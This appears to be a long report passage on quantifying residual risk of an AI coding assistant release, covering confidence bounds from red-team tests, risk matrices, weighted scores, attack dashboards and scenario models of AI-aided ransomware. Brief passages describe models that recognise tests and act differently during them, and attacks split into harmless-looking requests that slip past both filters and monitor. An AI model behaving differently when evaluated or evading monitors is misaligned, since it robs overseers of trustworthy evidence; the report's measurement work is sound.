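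AI companies rarely need to demonstrate anything close to one in a billion, and Butler and Finelli note that a very low failure rate per hour becomes testable if a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly. For a system with one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second, the million years of testing falls to 16 days. Some uses of AI meet these conditions, but the example release does not. A public coding assistant receives requests constantly, and an expert may need longer to judge whether a long conversation gave real help with a break-in than the conversation itself took.

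The example release may be far safer than its tests can show, but the company cannot claim that level of safety based on those tests. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Only years of operation could establish that record, and a large outage on 15 January 1990 then interrupted it.

### Ways in which tests differ from real use

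All the bounds so far apply only to attempts like the ones the testers made. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to cause the harm, what they count as harmful, what kind of attacker they have in mind and how they choose their samples. A company can change any of these and get a different rate from the same model. If the testers of the example release counted only complete, working attacks as successes, they may have recorded zero despite several conversations in which the assistant gave most of what a criminal would need.

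**Testers who are weaker than real attackers** make a product look safer than it is. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a team would defeat an unsafe product 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the product is safe by nine. If a weaker team would defeat the unsafe product 5% of the time and the safe one 1% of the time, its failure raises those odds by only about 4%.

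Test results depend on the testers' resources as well as their skill. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which larger evaluation budgets revealed higher success rates on cyber tasks. That work concerns what models can do, not how well safeguards hold, but it suggests that a criminal willing to pay for more computing could get more out of the assistant than testers on a small budget did. A test can also overstate the risk from ordinary users, because red-teamers who have read the filters' documentation may do better than most criminals would.

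**Tests that do not resemble real use** can bias the result in either direction. The monitor's results are likely to be too optimistic, because staff who write a harmful transcript for a test tend to make the harm recognisable, while a criminal has reason to disguise it. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. Estimates for the broader population need a wider interval, because they depend on which questions were drawn for the test. NIST compared the two measures using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and found that some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed set but not on the broader population.

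NIST also found that question writers' difficulty ratings for one set of science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. If the same is true of harmful transcripts, staff cannot rely on their own sense of which ones a monitor is likely to miss. Even the wider interval applies only to similar questions, so it does not cover transcripts in another language or from attacks nobody at the company has thought of.

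**Models that recognise a test** may behave differently during it. The usual worry is that a model refuses more firmly, or shows less of its ability, when it detects an evaluation, so the results understate the risk. The International Network tells evaluators to report any model output that mentions the possibility of being in a test, and to discuss how this affects the result. It adds that a model may recognise a test even when its output doesn't mention one, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. A company therefore cannot correct its results for this effect by a known amount.

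This kind of behaviour would also undo the benefit of a large sample. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers it is being tested, all the results depend on that one choice. In the extreme case, the 300 attempts on the example release would provide no more evidence than one, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 95%. Filters that run as separate programs would not share the model's strategy, so the whole product might be less affected than the model alone.

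**Saturated benchmarks** are tests on which strong models all score so highly that the scores no longer distinguish them. This hides increases in ability. If last year's model and this year's both complete 49 of 50 practice break-ins, the company has not learned whether the new one can handle much harder targets, and a reader may wrongly infer that the risk has stayed the same. This weakens the argument by Koessler and colleagues for relying mainly on capability thresholds, because capability tests give fairly certain results only while models still fail some of them. A high score on a safety benchmark can also mislead if the questions, or ones very like them, were in the model's training data, because the model may refuse those requests but comply with new ones.

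Replacing a saturated benchmark tends to reduce systematic uncertainty but increase sampling uncertainty. The new test may be much closer to the ability that matters, but its error bars are wide because it has far fewer questions. Bowyer and colleagues observe that harder, more realistic tests need expert writers, so they often contain only tens or hundreds of questions for each task. They cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to build, and a test of machine-learning skill with 75 tasks.

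**When a product changes after testing**, the test results apply to a version the company no longer sells. The change may make the product safer or less safe. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an older experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

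If the company gives the coding assistant web access after the red-teamers have finished, or swaps in a newer model, the 300 attempts no longer support the 1.0% bound. Attempts made before a repair don't count toward the bound either. If the testers had succeeded on attempt 200 and the company had then patched the weakness, only the last 100 attempts would have tested the current product, and their bound would be about 3%.

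Less visible changes can also affect test results. The International Network notes that the same model can behave differently depending on which company runs it, whether that company has compressed it to save computing power, and settings the evaluator never sees. An evaluator who unknowingly tests a degraded version will probably underestimate what the model can do.

Most of these five biases tend to make the product look safer than it is, so a determined attacker's true success rate could well be above the calculated bound. The analysts should say how far above they think it might be, rather than present the 1.0% as if it accounted for all the uncertainty.

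### Current guidance on error bars and reporting

Researchers agree that evaluation results need error bars, but disagree on how to calculate them. Miller recommends the standard error from the central limit theorem, adjusted where necessary for groups of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept this for tests with thousands of questions but reject it for tests with fewer than a few hundred, where they found that even the adjusted intervals contained the true value less often than claimed. The disagreement makes little difference to most comparisons between models on large benchmarks. But the results that matter most to a residual-risk indicator are often zero or close to it, and there Bowyer and colleagues have the better case, because Miller's method gives a result of zero an error bar of zero width, which is plainly wrong.

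In its February 2026 report, NIST puts more weight on stating assumptions than on any one formula. It asks evaluators to say which measure of accuracy they are estimating, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST also demonstrates an approach that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability, which often narrows the uncertainty intervals. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about the questions, although NIST says evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

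NIST also published voluntary draft guidance on running such tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyze and report the results. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, but invited comments until 31 March 2026 from others who use evaluation reports, including business decision-makers.

The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on that draft. Under the guidance, evaluators should report standard errors or intervals, and record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, including whether the safeguards were on. Evaluators should keep full logs as well as summary scores. If they adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model, they should do so on one set of questions and report results on another. If an AI system grades the answers, they should compare a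 sample of its grades with human judgements.

The guidance also encourages preregistration, which means fixing the research approach and objectives before collecting data. This protects against selective reporting, which error bars don't reveal. Suppose the true success rate against the example release were 1%. A round of 300 independent attempts would still have no successes about one time in 20. If the company ran ten rounds and showed the board only the best one, there would be about a 40% chance that the board saw a round with no successes.

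Much of this advice would improve the company's record of its tests, but it doesn't solve the board's problem. The International Network's guidance excludes red-team testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, and NIST's draft deals with automated benchmarks. The 300 attempts by human testers therefore fall outside both documents, so the company has to set its own reporting standard for them. At a minimum, its record should give the number of testers and the number of attempts, the exact version they attacked, what they counted as a success, how long each tester had, how many rounds the company ran, and the correlation the analysts assumed when they calculated the bound.

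## Combining results with scores, heat maps and control-effectiveness formulas

The company behind the example release now has two test results. Its testers failed in all 300 attempts to get past the safeguards, and its monitor missed 12 of 200 harmful transcripts. A real product would have dozens more results, on privacy, bias, dangerous advice and other harms. Someone has to combine them into a rating before reporting to the board. The usual methods are coloured grids, weighted scores and formulas. All of them discard information, and some can rank risks in the wrong order.

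### Likelihood-severity matrices

A risk matrix, or heat map, is a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. The company colours each cell in advance, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. An analyst then places each risk in a cell and reads off the colour.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that rating risks with a matrix can be worse than guessing. In his four-cell example, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is their product. A risk is "low" if both numbers are under 0.5, "high" if both are over 0.5, and "medium" otherwise. He also assumes that worse events happen less often, with severity equal to 0.75 minus probability.

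| Probability | Severity | Product | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Every risk rated low has a product above 0.125, and every risk rated medium has a product below it. A manager who used the matrix to pick the larger of a low risk and a medium one would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

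The trouble is that risks with the same product of probability and severity lie on a curve, which a grid of rectangular cells cannot follow. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post explaining Cox's argument, sets out three conditions that Cox thought a sensible matrix should meet. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A small rise in probability and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red, skipping yellow. Risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the extremes.

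Cox proved that only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The bottom row and the left column are green, the top right cell is red and the rest are yellow. With three equal bands on each axis, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, although its probability multiplied by its severity is 0.30. A risk with a probability and severity of 0.35 is yellow, with a product of only 0.12. A board worried mainly about rare disasters would get little help from this matrix.

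It is less clear how often matrices mislead in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's argument on Canadian data about 12 infections and other hazards of blood transfusion. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's example requires. They expect such correlations to be common, because risk management has made the worst events rarer. Yet the matrix ordered the real hazards correctly, since those rated medium had larger products of severity and frequency than those rated low.

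The reversal appeared only when the researchers added four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, with products of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a product of 3 was rated low. The loss of detail was present even without the artificial hazards, because the low category contained products from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

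People also disagree about where a risk belongs on the grid. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors could rate the same hazard in public leisure activities very differently, even after long reflection. They attribute this to differences in people's worldviews and beliefs.

Readers also have trouble with risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 people compared flood risks using either a matrix or a short text. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, which was not significantly better than the 7.2 for people with text. Each band on the matrix stood for values five times those of the band below, but the bands were labelled 1 to 5. When the researchers relabelled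 them 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 in the second experiment, the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4.

A leaflet from the Winton Centre at Cambridge, where Sutherland and colleagues did this work, reports that people also favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. This matters for residual risk because companies often re-rate a risk after adding a control, to show that the control works, according to *Risk matrices*, an article from the University of Ballarat in Australia. If the border between yellow and green is at 20%, a control that cuts a probability from 21% to 19% moves the risk from yellow to green, while one that cuts it from 39% to 21% changes nothing on the matrix.

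Defenders of matrices accept much of this. Julian Talbot (2018) repeats Cox's list of limitations, but considers matrices very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop and for presenting data. In a direct reply to Cox, Talbot also objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is poor and that the paper doesn't properly describe likelihood. Better definitions would help with the disagreements that Ball and Watt found, but not with the four-cell example, where every probability and severity is exact.

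Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, offers a better defence in the comments under the Eight to Late post. He describes a matrix whose five levels on each axis have specific engineering definitions. A risk board gathers data on each risk, places the risk in a cell and plans the work needed to reduce it, without multiplying the levels. If each cell stands for an agreed action, the matrix isn't being used to show which of two products is larger, and most of Cox's criticism no longer applies.

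For the example release, this means setting the band boundaries where the board's decision changes. The UK's National Risk Register has a likelihood band from 0.2% to 1%, which contains the board's lower limit of 0.5%. A company that borrowed those bands could put the risk in the correct band and still not know whether to release the product to the public. Bands of under 0.5%, 0.5% to 5% and over 5% would match the board's three options. Where a matrix has to cover a wider range, bands that grow by a constant factor are better than bands of equal width. If each band covers a factor of ten and the colours follow the diagonals, the matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order only when their values for likelihood times impact are within about a factor of ten of each other.

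A risk matrix can't combine risks. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard's warning that no particular number of low risks adds up to a medium one, so a director who sees twelve risks rated low can't tell from them how large the total risk is. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows a single matrix for harm to people, the environment, finances and reputation only if the losses can be expressed in common terms, such as money.

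### Weighted composites

A weighted composite turns each finding into a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for AI systems. It sorts more than 1,200 reported incidents into 29 types of vulnerability and scores each type by adding six weighted parts. Each part runs from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to 1, so the total also lies between 0 and 1.

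The first part combines likelihood L and impact I, after rescaling, in the formula

U = 1 − e^(−aLI)

where a is a constant that the organisation chooses. The other five parts cover the sensitivity of the setting, the level of oversight that regulators expect, technical weaknesses, public exposure, and the risk left after safeguards. Organisations may set their own weights.

Adding the factors together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Suppose all six weights are equal. A vulnerability with almost no chance of causing harm (U = 0.1) but 0.9 on everything else scores 0.77. One that is likely to cause serious harm (U = 0.95), with 0.6 on everything else, scores 0.66. The nearly harmless one ranks higher because its setting is more sensitive and more heavily regulated.

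The same feature makes the total a poor measure of residual risk. Safeguards mainly affect the last of the six parts. If the parts are weighted equally, perfect safeguards that cut this part from 0.8 to zero would remove the risk entirely but lower the total by only 0.13.

The formula for U is also least sensitive to differences between the largest risks, although Muhammad and colleagues write that it makes high-risk combinations escalate disproportionately. If a is 4, raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.22 to U, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.01.

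CORTEX bases its likelihood score on how often a type of incident appears in a public database compared with other types. The score reflects what people have reported, not the chance of harm per use or per year. Emerging risks may score only 1 or 2 out of 5 because few reports exist yet, even though these may be the risks the board cares about most for a new AI model.

CORTEX does model uncertainty. It draws each input at random from a range, recalculates the score 10,000 times and reports the middle value and a high one. But in the example settings, likelihood and impact vary by only 10% either way. An analyst who knows a probability only to within a factor of ten would still get a narrow band, because its width comes from the chosen 10%.

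Weighted scores can still be useful. A second blog post, Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), points out that simple linear scores can outperform intuition if someone has checked their predictions against outcomes, but that many risk scores are never checked this way. A company could reasonably use a composite score to decide which of 200 internal tools to examine first, and then see whether the high-scoring tools had more problems. When the company is deciding whether to approve a powerful new model, it has no such set of similar cases to check the score against, and the board can't tell from a score of 0.66 which harm is responsible for it.

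### Attack success rates as risk scores

Red-teaming products run many automated attacks and summarise the results on a dashboard. Their basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Products differ in what counts as one attack and what counts as a success.

In Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard*, an AI judge scores each finding from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 or more is critical, and the cut-offs for high, medium and low are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. All four levels count as successes, even though the lowest means only "minimal compliance" with the attacker's goal. Ten attacks that each produced a fragment of help therefore raise the success rate as much as ten that produced complete instructions. The dashboard shows the severities separately from this rate, so readers who check them can see the difference. It also displays an overall risk level based on "aggregated findings",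 but gives no formula for combining them.

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a risk score from 0 to 100 that depends on the number and severity of successful attacks. The product runs each attack several times but counts it once if any run succeeds, so an attack that works one time in ten affects the score as much as one that always works. The score sensibly leaves out attacks that end in an error, but a high error rate would mean the test covered less than planned.

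Palo Alto Networks describes a score of 0 as "practically no risk". If a similar tool had run the 300 failed attacks on the example release, the score would presumably have been 0, although those results are consistent with a success rate of 1% or, if the attempts were closely related, several times that. Twenty failed attacks would also have scored 0, because a score based only on successful attacks doesn't reflect how many were tried when all of them fail.

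The attack success rate depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the product under test. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed, the rate is 10%. Adding 900 old attacks that every modern model refuses lowers it to 1%, although the product is no safer.

It is reasonable to use these scores to compare two versions of one product if the attacks, the judge and the settings stay the same. A jump from 2% to 9% in the updated version is a good reason to delay the update. The scores are much weaker evidence of how the product will hold up against real criminals, who choose their attacks after seeing which ones work.

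Both products let human reviewers correct the AI judge's verdicts, then recalculate the scores. This is useful because AI judges make mistakes, but it also lets someone at the company lower the score before executives see it. Palo Alto Networks includes the original and corrected verdicts, the reviewer's identity and the time in its exported reports, so a director can at least ask how many corrections lowered the score.

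### The worst-category rule

A company can give the whole product the rating of its worst category instead of averaging the categories. If cyber risk is high and every other risk is low, the product is rated high.

The worst-category rule suits ordinal scales because it uses only the order of the levels. In the earlier example, one system had ratings of 3 and 3 and the other had 1 and 4, and renumbering the scale changed which had the higher average. Under this rule, the second system ranks as riskier with any numbering that keeps the levels in order. The rule also prevents a good privacy record from offsetting a serious danger in another category.

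Because the rule counts only the worst category, one high rating gives the same result as five, and a company that fixes four of the five sees no improvement in its overall rating. The rule also becomes stricter as categories are added. If each of ten categories had an independent 10% chance of a mistaken high rating, there would be a 65% chance of at least one mistake, which would be enough to rate the whole product high. Ratings must also be comparable across categories, or one team's harsh standards will determine every result.

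The worst-category rule makes sense when a single unacceptable harm is enough to stop a release, as it would be for the board in the example. The rating should include the category that determined it, as in "high because of cyber risk", so that directors know what to ask about.

### Trees and profiles

Another way to combine results is to summarise them in stages and keep every stage visible. NIST has been developing such a measure, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In its pilot report, NIST defines contextual robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including real-world settings and users' expectations in them.

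In slides about the programme, NIST describes the output of CoRIx as a tree, "not a single real-valued score". The bottom level contains individual answers from users and from annotators, who review the conversations. Each level above may use an average, a maximum, a plot or text to summarise the one below, and the whole tree is the score. *Branching Out* (2025) formally defines the method and applies it to combinations of benchmarks, user feedback and expert annotation.

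In an invented example from NIST's slides, three users and two annotators answer a few questions about the system in ordinary use, and the averages of their answers combine into a field-testing figure of 0.454. The same steps for red teaming give 0.838. The figure for fairness and bias, one level up, is the maximum of the two, 0.838. A reader who saw only that number would not know that the figure for ordinary use was little more than half as large, but a tree shows both.

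Five people's answers can't justify a figure with three decimal places. A tree makes this easier to notice because the reader can trace 0.838 back to the few answers behind it.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for model testing, red teaming and field testing. The team decided only after testing how test items would map onto the quality being measured. That is understandable in a pilot, and NIST expects that later evaluations could set the mapping at the design stage. A company should set it before using a tree for a decision, because anyone who chooses between an average and a maximum after seeing the results can also choose the figure at the top of the tree.

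CoRIx is not a ready-made tool for boards. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed to test for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this type in September 2026, so other organisations can try the approach, but they would have to show for themselves that it helps directors make decisions.

A board could receive only the top two levels of the tree, as a profile with one line for each harm and no overall figure, and have access to the rest. Directors would then weigh the harms against each other themselves, which takes longer and may lead them to different answers. That is often appropriate for a decision about acceptable risk, because the weights in a composite score are judgements about what matters, and directors have more authority to make those judgements than the analyst who built the spreadsheet.

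### The control-effectiveness formula

None of the methods so far calculates residual risk from inherent risk. A common formula does so directly:

residual risk = (1 − k) × inherent risk

Here k is the effectiveness of the controls, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) applies the formula to AI agents in finance, in a preliminary attempt to connect a mathematical measure of an agent's risk to governance. It estimates k from the number of incidents before and after a control is introduced. If a human approval step reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, then k is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8, and a fifth of the risk remains.

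The formula is simple and correct if k means the fraction of risk removed. But it takes k as a single value, and a small uncertainty in k can produce a large relative uncertainty in the residual risk. If analysts know only that k lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the residual risk is between 10% and 40% of the original, a fourfold range. The effect is stronger for more effective controls. Raising k from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the residual risk.

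Sampling uncertainty alone produces a range almost that wide in Dixon's example. If incidents happen independently, counts of 100 and 20 are compatible with values of k from about 0.68 to 0.88, at 95% confidence, so between 12% and 32% of the risk could remain. This range assumes nothing else changed between the two years. If the company also used the agent less in the second year, the calculation wrongly attributes the effect of that drop to the approval step.

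Counting incidents also treats them all as equally serious. Suppose that 98 of the original 100 cost $1,000 each and the other two cost $1 million each. If the approval step stops 80 of the small ones, k is 0.8 by number of incidents, but total losses fall by only about 4%. Human approval might easily work this way, because reviewers get good at spotting the routine errors they see every week.

When there are several categories of risk, Dixon multiplies each remainder by a weight and adds the results. One suggestion is to set each weight to the category's share of past losses. A category that has never caused a loss then has a weight of zero, so an unprecedented catastrophe adds nothing to residual risk, whatever its estimated size. Banks with long records of ordinary losses might accept this for routine risks, but it would be a serious error for a new AI model whose worst possible harms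 have not happened yet.

If the company uses the example release's zero successes in 300 attempts as its "after" figure, k is exactly 1 and the formula gives a residual risk of zero. Using an upper bound on the success rate avoids this, but the company then has to combine that bound with the monitor's miss rate.

### Combining the example release's results

Suppose that criminals make 10,000 serious attempts a year to use the assistant for a break-in. No test produced this number; the analysts chose it to make the calculation possible. They want to know how many attempts the safeguards would fail to block and the monitor would also fail to flag. That number is

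attempts × rate of getting past the safeguards × rate at which the monitor misses those that get past

The last rate refers only to successful attacks. The monitor's test doesn't measure it, because none of the planted transcripts came from an attacker who had beaten the safeguards. The analysts must therefore assume some relation between the two kinds of failure.

| Assumptions | Get past the safeguards | Monitor misses | Neither blocked nor flagged, per year |
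|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 0% | 6% | 0 |
| Upper bounds, with independent safeguards | 0.99% | 10.2% | about 10 |
| Upper bound, where whatever beats the safeguards also beats the monitor | 0.99% | 100% | about 99 |
| The same, with clustered red-team attempts | 6.5% | 100% | about 650 |

The first row is what a slide would show if someone simply multiplied the observed rates. The second allows for sampling uncertainty and assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch a successful attack as any other harmful conversation.

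That assumption is often wrong. A criminal who splits a break-in into a series of innocent-looking programming questions might get past both the filters and the monitor because no single request looks harmful. The filters and the monitor may also share a weakness if the company built them on the same model or trained them on the same examples. In the third row the two always fail together, so the monitor adds no protection and the figure is ten times higher. If half of the successful attacks also escaped the monitor, the figure would be about 50.

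The fourth row keeps this assumption and uses the earlier 6.5% bound, which applies to attempts with a correlation of 0.3. If the monitor were independent of the safeguards, the same correlation between attempts would give about 66 instead of 650.

All the figures after the first are bounds under stated assumptions, not forecasts. The true number could be zero in every row, but it could also be more than 650 if real attackers are better than the testers or make more than 10,000 attempts. An attacker who gets past both defences may still not cause a $1 million loss, so the company needs a scenario model of the remaining steps before it can compare any of these figures with the board's 0.5% limit.

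Multiplying two 95% bounds does not produce a 95% bound. The bound on the safeguards has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The monitor's bound is the top of a two-sided interval, so its chance of being too low is about 2.5%. The product can be too low only if at least one of the two bounds is, so its confidence is at least about 92.5%. The real confidence may be higher, because when one bound is slightly too low the other is usually high enough to compensate. Without calculating how much higher, "about 10, at 95% confidence" would be unsupported even if the safeguards were independent.

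"Flagged" also needs a definition. If staff review a flagged conversation two days later, the criminal has already received the help. The company could close the account and perhaps warn the target, but it should not count that attempt as prevented. In the second row, about 99 attempts get past the safeguards, and calling the remaining risk "10" assumes staff act on 89 of them in time.

Two further tests would narrow the range between 10 and 650. If 30 testers had made 10 attempts each, again without success, the bound in the last row would have been about 360. The company could also switch off the filters, collect attacks that then succeed, and check how many the monitor catches. Those attacks might be easier to detect than ones that beat the full set of safeguards, but they would give the analysts some evidence of how well the monitor detects successful attackers. If the monitor missed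 most of them, the company would know that its 94% detection rate is a poor guide to how well it catches the attacks that matter most.

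## Estimating probabilities from scenarios, and allowing for errors in the model

The bounds for the example release, from about 10 to about 650 a year, are for attempts that get past both the safeguards and the monitor, not for costly break-ins. To estimate the chance of a costly break-in, the analysts need a scenario model, which lists the steps that would lead to the harm and gives each one a probability.

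The board can compare the resulting figure with its limit, but the figure depends on dozens of judgements. If the model is wrong, the range around it may be far too narrow.

### From a scenario to a distribution

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a model. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and spies. Both papers come mainly from SaferAI, which graded the twelve companies' safety frameworks.

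The team first chose which cyberattack scenarios to model. Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method, and the team's scheme allows 560 combinations. The team dropped those that were unrealistic, had little historical precedent or were unlikely to change much with AI, and modelled nine. They range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. In the scenario that the team documents most fully, criminal gangs of about ten people use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to attack firms with 75 to 250 employees.

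The team then splits the scenario into factors that someone can estimate:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The team calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and encrypting the files. It takes these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimates the chance of each one given that the previous step succeeded.

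The next step is to estimate a baseline without AI from incident reports, surveys and expert review. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues assume 10 gangs that each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has nine steps, with chances of success from 50% to about 90%. Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. At roughly $0.8 million per successful attack, the annual harm is about $102 million. Small errors compound because the estimates are multiplied. If all nine estimates were a tenth too high, the product would be more than twice the correct figure.

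Ideally, the team would estimate what AI adds by comparing attacks with and without it, but hardly any such data exist, so it uses benchmark results as indirect evidence. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty, picks about five from each benchmark and, for each one, asks experts to imagine an AI system that can solve that task and all the easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate how likely a gang with full access to that system is to complete a particular step of the attack.

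Some of these links are weak. Murray and colleagues use Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the files. They acknowledge that the benchmark is a poor fit for this purpose, and that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to an increase in any of the factors.

The team collects the answers through expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' knowledge into estimates. For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer alone again. The discussion can bring out facts that one expert missed, and answering separately reduces the pressure to agree with whoever spoke most confidently.

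The process is time-consuming. The ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, and Murray and colleagues report that a single model can take up to a month of part-time work. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part, and used them only for the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, they prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists.

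Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and records the result. After 100,000 repetitions, the results form a distribution from which an analyst can read a middle value, a range or the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's answers together, so the simulation doesn't average away disagreements between experts.

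### One published result and the width of its range

For the ransomware scenario with the AI systems of autumn 2025, Murray and colleagues estimate annual damage of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, with a most likely value of $103 million. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so 5% of the simulation's results were lower and 5% were higher. The estimates behind these figures came from the simulated experts, not the human panel.

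| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Victim's recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total annual damage, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1,750 million | 200 |

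Multiplying the four low ends together, and then the four high ends, would give a range from about $0.3 million to $9.5 billion. That is much too wide, because all four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The simulation allows for this.

Multiplying the best guesses for each step can also be misleading. The most likely success probabilities for the nine attack steps multiply to about 11%, but the most likely value for the whole attack is 1.6%. The distributions for several steps have long tails towards low probabilities, and a low value for any one step pulls down the product.

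The chance of success contributes most to the width of this range, followed by the number of gangs. Even if the chance of success were known exactly, the top of the range would still be about fifty times the bottom, by a rough calculation that treats the factors as independent. In a formal analysis across all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree. One well-chosen study will therefore probably narrow such an estimate less than a company hopes.

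Reporting only the most likely value, $103 million, would mislead. If the logarithm of the damage followed a bell curve between the same two ends, rare large results would raise the average to about $450 million, more than four times the most likely value. The $103 million also comes from a simulation, while the baseline of $102 million comes from plain multiplication, so the small difference between them is not evidence that AI adds almost nothing.

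Even a 200-fold range leaves out important uncertainty. Answering the same questions, the human panel estimated much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. A board shown only the simulated range would not learn that the human panel had produced a very different distribution.

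Some of the simulated experts' results also look like artefacts. In two of the nine scenarios, the model gave a lower risk with current AI than without it. In their written rationales, the simulated experts attributed this to the friction of using unreliable tools. Murray and colleagues point out that they also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average.

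Human experts also make mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently after overlooking that baseline. An expert who disagrees strongly with the rest of a panel has reason to give a wider range, but some of the nine did this consistently and others hardly at all. However, there is some evidence, from one person, that reviewers catch large errors in familiar material. Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities in a baseline model before sending it to a reviewer, and he objected to all three.

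The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so their results are close to estimates of inherent risk. To estimate residual risk, a company would have to multiply those results by the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest this step but don't include it. They also leave out improvements in defence, and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

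### The example release's chance of a costly break-in

The analysts of the example release already have estimates for the safeguards and the monitor. They now ask experts what would happen after an attempt gets past both. The experts' best guesses are:

- 1 in 5 of these criminals goes on to attack a real target;
- 1 in 20 of those attacks succeeds;
- 1 in 10 successful attacks costs the victim at least $1 million;
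- 1 in 20 of those costly attacks would have failed without the assistant.

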